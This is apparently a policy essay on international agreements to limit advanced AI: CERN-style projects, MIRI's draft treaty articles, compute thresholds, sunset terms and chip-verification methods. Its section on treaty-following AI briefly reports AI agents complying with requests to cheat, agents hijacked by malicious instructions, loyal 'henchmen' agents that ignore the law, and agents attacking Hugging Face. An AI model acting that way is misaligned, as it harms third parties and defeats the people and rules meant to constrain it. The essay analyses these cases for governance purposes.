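CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was founded in 1954. Its member states share the cost of particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. The convention doesn't limit what physicists do elsewhere, so CERN needs no inspectors.

Ho and colleagues suggest an AI Safety Project on this pattern. Governments, companies and charities would give researchers large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models, and the researchers would work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. The project could publish its safety findings. To encourage countries to join, it could also license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members.

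Access to models would be the hardest part to arrange because, unlike particle physicists, the researchers would be studying companies' commercial products. Someone with full access to a frontier model might copy its weights or learn how to build a rival. Ho and colleagues think some research could avoid this risk. Testing what a model can do often requires only sending it questions. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be good enough. The project could also hurt safety by drawing specialists away from the companies building the most capable models. Joint appointments would reduce that risk but bring back some of the conflicts of interest that make company staff poor substitutes for public advisers.

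In other proposals, the joint project would build frontier AI itself. Belfield imagines a partnership between the US government, its allies and companies that would start with a pilot and gradually absorb competing projects at secure sites. He argues that it could be safer and more legitimate than separate company or national projects. But it would start without China and deal with adversaries only at the end, so Beijing might see it much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan. It would also cost far more than CERN, which costs a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Belfield expected single training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars if trends continued.

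A shared laboratory slows AI development only if its members also agree to stop building similar systems elsewhere. Without that agreement, a shared laboratory for safety research is the easiest of these models to start, because nobody has to give anything up. It could also produce the tests that an aviation-style regulator would need before certifying anything.

### Combining the models

Several of the proposals Hatz reviewed combine features of different institutions instead of copying one. A cap on training compute could use challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and adjustable limits from the Montreal Protocol, while national regulators oversaw companies as they do in aviation. But none of these regimes offers a reliable way to make the United States or China comply. If one country cheated, the main penalty would be that the other stopped complying too, as in the nuclear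 treaties between Washington and Moscow. That threat can work for years, but an unrelated dispute can undermine it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine as its main reason.

| Model | Obligation | Inspector | Enforcement | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA | Most members give up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology | IAEA | Referral to the Security Council | Restrains latecomers more than leaders, and released models escape hardware controls |
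| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons; declare relevant plants | OPCW, through routine and challenge inspections | Loss of membership rights, recommended sanctions, referral to the Security Council | Operators can copy a model elsewhere and erase the evidence before inspectors get in |
| Montreal Protocol | Scheduled cuts that members can tighten | None; countries report their own figures | Trade restrictions on outsiders; a procedure for members that miss their targets | General-purpose AI has no ready substitute |
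| Civil aviation | Apply minimum safety standards | ICAO audits governments, which inspect airlines | Other countries can refuse flights | Standards may lag behind the technology, and military AI is exempt |
| CERN | Pay a share of the costs | None | None needed for research | Does not limit development elsewhere, and companies may withhold their models |

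## What do the draft treaties on advanced AI say?

One of the few complete drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has long warned about superintelligent AI. In November 2025 four of its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has a preamble and fifteen articles, each with notes on its precedents. The researchers describe the text as an illustration and its numbers as guesses. Where they had no precise definition or method, they often added a bracketed note that an annex would have to supply it.

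The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its writers say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The two texts share most of their articles but differ over who would be in charge.

### Aim, parties and the new body

Under Article I of MIRI's draft treaty, each country promises not to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Since nobody knows how much more progress it would take to reach ASI, countries must also forbid activities that "materially advance toward ASI". MIRI modelled the article on the opening of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology before it becomes established.

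Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The definition of ordinary AI comes from an American bill to protect whistleblowers, and MIRI admits that it may be too broad, since it should not cover software such as spellcheckers.

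Article III of MIRI's draft agreement puts the United States and China in charge. They are the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto decisions of a new Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement day to day. Other countries can join the agreement, but they get no vote unless the Council admits them. The draft does not specify who else might get a seat on the Council. MIRI cites the American-Soviet missile treaties, which left each side to check on the other, and what it calls the "NPT's Board of Governors", which is in fact the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

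The website version instead creates an International Superintelligence Agency. Its council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, and would decide most questions by majority. India or Brazil would probably prefer this version, but the United States and China could each lose a vote on their own AI industry.

### Limits on training and chips

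Article IV divides training runs by size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report the run in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.

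The lower limit for existing models is there because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they can try to stop people from greatly improving them. MIRI's precedent for a numerical cap is the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Its precedent for a cap below what countries already have is the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships.

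Article V requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, to be in a facility that the government has declared. Governments have 120 days to find all such clusters and register their locations and the type, number and serial numbers of their chips. They must update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. The naval treaty and START also began with inventories and serve as precedents. Owners could keep their chips, though a small company might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

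Article VI requires new chips to be tracked from the factory to the data centre and normally forbids selling them to countries outside the agreement. It draws on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, and on Western export controls during the Cold War. Article VII lets inspectors check what the chips are doing, a provision modelled on the cameras and seals used in nuclear plants. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip and the methods of monitoring factories to annexes, and the technical body would choose how to check chip use.

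### How long would the largest unmonitored cluster need?

Training compute is roughly:

chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a real training run achieves. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format, and MIRI assumes 50% utilisation. Sixteen H100s therefore perform:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

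At that speed they reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban at 10^24 FLOP in two years. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach the ban in 28 hours. The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore easily evade the reporting rule, but would need two years to train an illegal model from scratch.

The draft's limit on further training of existing models is a weaker point, and MIRI does not do the same calculation for it. Someone with sixteen H100s, too few to require registration, could download a powerful model that predates the agreement and reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

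The draft also has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could train a model to just under 10^22 FLOP, stop, and then train it further in another run of the same size. Inspectors could argue that the two were one run, or that the developer broke the general promise in Article I, but adding a sentence to the definitions would settle the matter.

Better algorithms are a bigger problem. MIRI uses an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the time needed to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would shrink like this:

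| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 244 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

After a little over four years, a developer could build a model that is illegal today and not have to report it. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 chips to fewer than one within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

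The threefold rate comes from years when researchers could experiment freely with a growing supply of chips, so an agreement that restricted both research and chips would probably slow it. At 1.5-fold a year, the same erosion would take about eleven years.

Under Article III, the head of the technical body can lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China can veto the change. MIRI presents the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the thresholds. But if algorithms keep improving, a fixed threshold will allow more powerful AI over time, so a country that wants more powerful AI only has to block every reduction. A better clause would lower the thresholds automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop the reductions.

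### Limits on research

Because of this erosion, MIRI also wants to restrict research, although it calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training across many small clusters, and better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Applied work in fields such as drug discovery would remain legal.

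The main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A less coercive precedent is the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

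Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on prohibited topics. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. It also suggests paying researchers to do other work, as Western governments did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

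The boundary between general and applied research would be very hard to draw. Suppose a doctoral student halves the compute needed to train a model that reads X-rays, and the method works equally well for chatbots. Her work is both medical research, which the draft encourages, and the kind of progress it is meant to stop. The website version would restrict more, including all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Both versions leave cases like hers to a research division that does not exist yet.

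### Inspections, disputes and the use of force

Article X protects whistleblowers, offers them asylum, and allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours. MIRI modelled the mechanism on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, while Article X requires the treaty's Council to approve each one by consensus. China and the United States could therefore each veto inspections on their own territory. The website version requires only a majority to approve an inspection.

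Article XI has the same problem. It gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days to answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can find a violation and call for sanctions or the surrender of chips, but only by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could be found in violation without its own agreement. Each country would therefore have to rely on its own intelligence, which both texts encourage, and respond on its own.

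Article XII allows a country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The country should normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, keep the action proportionate, and publish the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. A target that belongs to the agreement must not retaliate. MIRI cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

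MIRI admits that similar agreements often leave this threat unstated, but argues that stating it strengthens deterrence and lets the text limit abuse. The limits may well be useful, but the legal basis is weaker. The article relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about how far that right permits strikes before an attack, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A country outside the agreement has not promised to refrain from retaliating. Even if China had signed, it is hard to believe that it would treat an American strike on a Chinese data centre as unprovocative because of a paragraph it had agreed to years earlier.

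### Changing and leaving the agreement

Article XIII lets the technical body test models from permitted training runs to see whether the thresholds need changing. The idea comes from START, under which the two sides shared data from missile tests. Article XIV lets the American and Chinese governments amend the agreement for all members if they both agree. Other members can make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. The conference is modeled on those of the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, which take place every five years. Under the website version, a single member can block an amendment.

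Article XV of MIRI's draft makes the agreement permanent but lets a country leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. That wording is common in arms control, and the Outer Space Treaty has the same notice period. But the country must first destroy or hand over all its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. MIRI acknowledges that it could not readily find a precedent for this requirement.

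A country would most likely leave because it feared that someone outside the agreement was about to build a dangerous system, which is when it would least want to give up its chips. In the United States, the clause would also cover most of an industry's equipment. I doubt that two-thirds of the Senate would accept it.

Both versions also lack articles on signature, ratification, entry into force and official languages. A treaty lawyer could supply standard wording for most of these, but someone would still have to decide whether the agreement could take effect before China ratified it.

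### Less restrictive terms

MIRI accepts that governments do not yet have the political will for its agreement, and sketches a series of stages that could lead to it. It calls this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. In the second stage, the United States and China would:

- set up secure channels between senior officials for AI and cybersecurity
- tell each other in confidence once a year what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they use, and where the data centres are
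- give notice before training or releasing models above an agreed size.

Neither country would have to stop anything or reveal a model's weights. These promises are close to the declarations in Daley's hypothetical agreement, and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 already covers a small part of them. A government could keep every promise on the list and still race ahead. But the annual disclosures would give both countries some practice at counting chips before they had to agree on a limit.

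A middle option is a temporary cap on compute without a ban on research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines such a cap for China and the members of NATO. Finke assumes that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI under the cap, so it would slow development rather than stop it. At the threefold yearly rate, a cap left unchanged for five years would by then allow models that would take 243 times the capped amount of compute today.

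### When should the limits end?

In the paper accompanying its draft treaty, MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have had years of success solving alignment problems, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work for superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a carefully monitored global project. The treaty's articles don't include these conditions. They keep the limits in place until the American and Chinese governments both agree to change them.

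Finke looks at how eight earlier agreements or pairs of agreements end, including START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None defines a point at which the treaty has succeeded and ends. Their terms for ending mostly cover a country that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. He therefore compares several possible conditions for relaxing a cap on compute, using four criteria: whether the condition tracks the real danger, whether everyone can tell when it has been met, how much freedom it leaves each country, and whether it has worked before.

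A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but its expiry would not show that AI had become safe. Developers could also spend the last year preparing to race. Progress in safety research and preparedness tracks the danger much better, but is harder to measure and has little precedent. Finke considers asking a council of experts to judge that progress, though governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter. A period without serious AI incidents would be easier to measure, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and safe behaviour under the cap would not prove that larger models were safe.

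Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave early with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre had taken about that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider began building one. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

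The two plans give bargaining power to different governments. Under MIRI's draft, the limits continue unless both countries agree to lift them, so a country that is behind could hold the leader back even after AI had become safe. Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends unless governments renew it, so the most impatient government can end it by refusing every proposal for five years. A government that expects to be ahead will probably prefer Finke's plan, and one that expects to be behind will probably prefer MIRI's. I think whether the agreement continues or ends by default therefore matters more than the exact wording of the safety conditions.

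| | Training limit | Research limits | Who decides | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's full draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Yes | US and China, each with a veto | Permanent; 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |
| Website version | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Yes, broader | 15 countries, mostly by majority | Permanent; 12 months' notice and surrender of chips |
| MIRI's second stage | None, only advance notice | None | Each government | Not specified |
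| Finke's plan | A cap that members can raise | None | Members, with proposals from a new organisation | Five years, perhaps seven; four months' notice |

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

All of these drafts depend on people to follow the rules. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments also use AI agents that follow the rules automatically. Such an agent would obey its government's instructions unless they required it to break a particular treaty. For example, if an official told it to schedule a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP on a government cluster, it would refuse if the treaty prohibited runs that large.

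The article argues that this would reduce the need for intrusive inspections. It could also make promises to share the benefits of AI more credible, since a country that falls far behind has little means of enforcing them later. It would also address what the article calls "henchmen", AI agents that are loyal to a government but ignore the law. Human staff who are ordered to violate a treaty might object or tell a journalist, but an AI agent may do neither. The article cites experiments in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

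The first difficulty is technical. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that developers struggle to make AI systems reliably obey any set of constraints, and that attackers can hijack agents with malicious instructions. An agent that obeyed a treaty in every test might still break it in practice.

Even a perfectly obedient agent would prove little to a rival, because the Chinese government could show inspectors an agent that refuses to exceed the cap and keep a second one that does not. American inspectors would then have to find out which agents China was actually using, which could be as intrusive as checking the chips. The proposal also focuses on agents that governments use, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

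Agents would also have to interpret the treaty. The agent that refused the large run might receive an order for 200 runs just below 10^22 FLOP on the same model. It would have to decide whether the draft allows this, and an American agent might reach a different answer from a Chinese one. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or writing special rules into the treaty and creating a tribunal to settle disputes. It also argues that a state should be legally responsible for what its agents do. That would help after a violation, but negotiators would still need to write a clear text first.

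### Can the details wait?

Anyone can now read fifteen draft treaty articles with specific numbers and argue about each one. This greatly weakens the common objection that advocates of an AI treaty cannot say what would be in it. The objection was fair when most proposals were only a few paragraphs about an "IAEA for AI".

The objection still has some force where the drafts are vague or silent. Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement on how the limits would end as an obstacle to adopting them. Their concern is reasonable because a senator who supported a two-year pause might oppose a permanent one, and would want to know which it was before voting.

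Advocates can reply that negotiators work out the details during talks. MIRI expects governments to rewrite its text and notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspections to later agreements with each country. START's negotiators also worked out most of their text during the talks. Governments can agree to talk about AI before choosing a method for destroying chips, just as they could agree to talk about missiles before defining a ton.

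But START's negotiators knew from the start that they were counting missiles and warheads, while AI negotiators have not yet agreed on what they would count. Whether a government wants to negotiate at all can also depend on some details. American officials asking for permission to start talks could leave the exact cap blank, but they would have to say whether the agreement would let China veto the training of American models. Postponing definitions also has risks, as the seismic threshold of 1960 showed.

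So the reply holds for most of the annexes but not for the main bargain. Advocates should be able to say roughly how strict the limits would be, who could change them, what each side would get, and how the agreement would end.

### Who should write which clauses?

An engineer could write much of Articles II, IV and V without a diplomat, including the rules for counting FLOP in different number formats, converting other chips into H100-equivalents, and adding up successive training runs. An engineer could also draft the formula for lowering the cap each year, though the two governments would still argue about the rate. A second reader would help catch drafting errors. For example, the website version requires a military action to stop once "AIAI" has verified that the threat is over, but the text does not create any body with that name.

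Other clauses look technical but contain large concessions. Under Article VI of MIRI's draft, members can normally sell AI chips to each other. If the United States and China both joined, the United States would have to abandon much of its policy of keeping advanced chips from China. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need the approval of the whole Council, so the United States could continue to block them. Access to chips might attract Beijing, and an American negotiator would want something in return. MIRI presents this access as a general incentive for countries to join and doesn't say what China should give for it.

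Governments will also have to bargain over the size of the cap, the number of inspections, access to military data centres and the use of force, because they will weigh these against interests unrelated to computing. Taiwan is probably the hardest case. MIRI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so Article VI would be nearly useless without monitors in its factories. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for AI. However, the draft makes each member responsible for the chips in its own jurisdiction, and China claims Taiwan as part of its territory. China could sign the text as written and then demand to supervise TSMC, which neither Taiwan nor the United States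 would accept. Diplomats would need wording that lets inspectors into the factories without settling who governs the island.

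## How could each country check that the others comply?

Inspectors in TSMC's factories could count new AI chips before anyone used them, but the count would not show what the chips were later used for or how dangerous a model trained on them was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of it divide verification into three tasks: finding the chips, checking that nobody uses them for large training runs, and testing what models trained on them can do.

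Finding chips is the easiest task because they are physical objects that only a few companies make. Checking how they are used is harder because the same chips can train a model or run a finished one (inference), and an inspector can't tell which they are doing by looking at the racks. The evidence has to come from logs, electrical measurements or network traffic, which may also reveal a company's most valuable secrets.

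Testing a model adds further problems. The inspecting country must be sure it is testing the real model and not a weaker substitute, and the owner must be sure nobody steals the model during the test. The test must also measure the model's capabilities accurately, but according to MIRI's summary, AI capabilities were still growing faster in 2026 than evaluators' ability to measure them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), also distinguishes between declared and undeclared computing. A country can show that it used its declared chips as it said, but it can't fully prove that it has no secret data centre, so its rivals have to keep looking for one.

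The main methods differ in what they reveal, how much access they need and how soon they could work:

| Method | What it can show | Intrusiveness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Where large data centres are | Low, though electricity records need the host's help | Works now for large sites |
| Chip registers and supply-chain records | How many chips exist and who should have them | Moderate | Feasible now for new chips, patchy for old ones |
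| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips at a site | High | Works now |
| Monitoring devices | What kind of work the chips do | High, unless the devices limit what they reveal | Needs years of research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false records | High for the staff involved | Could start now, with uncertain results |

### Satellites and electricity

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that outsiders would lose sight of a data centre if it had fewer than about 10,000 H100 chips, which draw around 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with no noticeable external cooling, and they use about as much electricity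 as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

These limits are a problem for MIRI's draft treaty, which bans training above 10^24 FLOP. If H100s run at half their top speed, 10,000 of them reach that threshold in 28 hours, 1,000 in 12 days and 100 in about four months. A site too small for satellites to identify reliably could break the ban in less than two weeks. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list would set the threshold at 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach. A higher threshold is much easier to verify from outside, but it allows more powerful models.

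The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. It applies only to sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Counting chips

Public records are much better at showing who bought AI chips than where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which put the number of frontier AI chips worldwide at 20.2 million and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Many of the rest could probably be traced too, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Epoch had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for the largest sites.

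New chips are easier to track. They come from fewer than 20 factories, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to pause AI training. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposes a global chip register that records every transfer.

Inspectors could check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 1% of the declared chips at a large site were missing, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But this method can't detect undeclared chips.

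A chip can also help prove its location. Several servers send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to prove its identity, because anyone who extracts it can make another machine answer instead. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. MIRI still called for better tamper-proofing in its March 2026 summary.

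The United States may soon require something similar for its own purposes. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and that the Senate has a companion version in its annual defence bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, would have to run the system. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that in July 2026 the bureau was struggling with its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

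### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, look for tampering, and install cameras and seals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these measures as "currently deployable", although visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audit standard it describes includes destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who defined it consider it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

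Inspectors who visit a data centre can see what it could do, but not what it did last month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that owners switch off their chips when the available methods can't establish how they are being used, and that inspectors check that the chips stay off. This needs no new technology, but companies would lose the use of expensive equipment, so governments have a strong economic reason to develop better verification methods.

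One option is to limit the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of 128 that exchange data quickly among themselves but slowly with everything else. The outside connection would be fast enough to deliver text to users, but too slow for the groups to train a model together efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this especially promising because inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code.

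Another option is to account for every hour of chip time. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator logs its work, and inspectors repeat a sample of it on computers that both countries trust. If the log leaves even 3% of those hours unexplained, H100s could perform about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, close to the level MIRI would ban. The trusted computers would also have to be secure enough that neither country could use them to steal the other's models.

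### Monitoring devices

Baker and colleagues describe three kinds of technical monitoring. Security features inside the chips could record the most about the chips' work, but China would have to trust hardware from an American company such as Nvidia. Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. Some taps and sensors could be added to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a whole cluster's connection to the outside world, without processors that both governments would have to trust.

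Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip in a laboratory and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He built a detector that learned the pattern of permitted work so that it could flag anything else. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training that he had mixed into permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

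The experiment used one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the operator tampers with that recording, the detector can miss training without any sign of a problem. A data centre that monitored 10,000 chips separately would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour at the same rate, though combining the chips' signals might reduce the number.

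Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They suggest pilot programmes, and contests in which specialists try to defeat the equipment.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Employees may know about violations that no sensor would detect. Defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example. Governments could protect and reward people who report violations, and inspectors could interview engineers separately and compare their answers.

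Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblowing simple and well established, but can't say how effective they would be. Much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Small sites are harder to find this way too, because they need fewer staff. These methods might also reveal more about American violations than Chinese ones, since an engineer in California who reported a secret training run might lose her job, while one in China could go to prison.

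Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without anyone's permission, but they often can't show their evidence to other countries without exposing those sources.

### What past inspections suggest

In June 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, published *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The paper analyses how earlier treaties organised inspections, using the centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. It sorts the mechanisms by who did the inspecting: the parties themselves, a new organisation created by the treaty, or an existing organisation.

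Two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors for 95% of their verification mechanisms, while treaties with more members used an organisation for 47.4% of theirs. The organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

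The numbers behind this are small. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same 99 mechanisms, although they counted 31 agreements, and found that organisations were responsible for only about 21 of the mechanisms. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event, and they classify what treaties provide for, not how well the inspections worked. The recommendation also relies on the type of monitoring that is least ready for AI, since a camera can show that nobody has opened a container of uranium but not what a chip is calculating.

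Andersson Sundén and colleagues give three reasons why arms control is an imperfect guide:

- Inspectors can test for a banned nerve agent such as sarin, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors might have to judge whether a capability is dangerous as well as whether something is present.
- International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
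- The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

A cap on training compute would reduce the first problem, because inspectors would measure quantities. Pay is also less of an obstacle than it looks. The chemical weapons organisation has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many AI inspectors $1 million a year each would cost $100 million annually, very little compared with what the industry spends on chips. But governments would have to accept salaries far above those of their own officials. The speed of change is the hardest problem, because every new monitoring method could reopen negotiations over access.

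### What remains to negotiate

Even with perfect sensors, governments would still have to negotiate terms such as the number of inspections. In 1963 Washington and Moscow disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow seven inspections a year or three, and neither number was based on seismology. A quota for AI would protect data centres from constant visits, but it would be more useful to the country with better intelligence about which sites to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 100 kilowatts. Twenty random visits a year would find very little among so many.

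Governments would also have to agree on managed access, which means letting inspectors check a particular fact while the host protects unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. A data centre could let inspectors count chips and trace cables but hide customers' names. A sealed device could report only whether a training run had stayed below the cap.

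Daley wants filterable equipment and limits on how long inspectors may keep the data. He cites experiments that reduced the amount of information revealed, but only in six narrow verification tasks. Governments could reduce the problem by keeping military and commercial AI in separate buildings, and they could start before any agreement.

Who employs the inspectors affects both trust in their findings and how quickly countries can reach a deal. American officials would probably trust American inspectors most, but China would suspect them of spying. The United States and China might reach a deal faster if they inspected each other, but an international organisation's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Chennery and colleagues report that 9 of the 13 treaty provisions for challenge inspections in the Alva Myrdal data assign the inspections to an organisation. They suggest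 that governments start by overseeing their own laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate.

They would also have to decide how large a secret training run they needed to catch, how reliably, and how soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests aiming to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. Timing may matter as much as certainty. Daley points out that if countries discover a violation only after someone has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened but get no warning. MIRI's draft gives a host 24 hours to admit inspectors after a challenge, by which time 10,000 H100s could have almost finished an illegal run.

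Finally, someone has to judge a suspected breach. MIRI's draft lets the United States or China veto a verdict against itself. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing patterns to trigger an inspection automatically, because governments rarely accuse a country with a powerful ally. Someone would still have to decide whether what the inspectors found was a breach. The trigger's sensitivity would also become a political question, since catching every violation might mean inspections every day.

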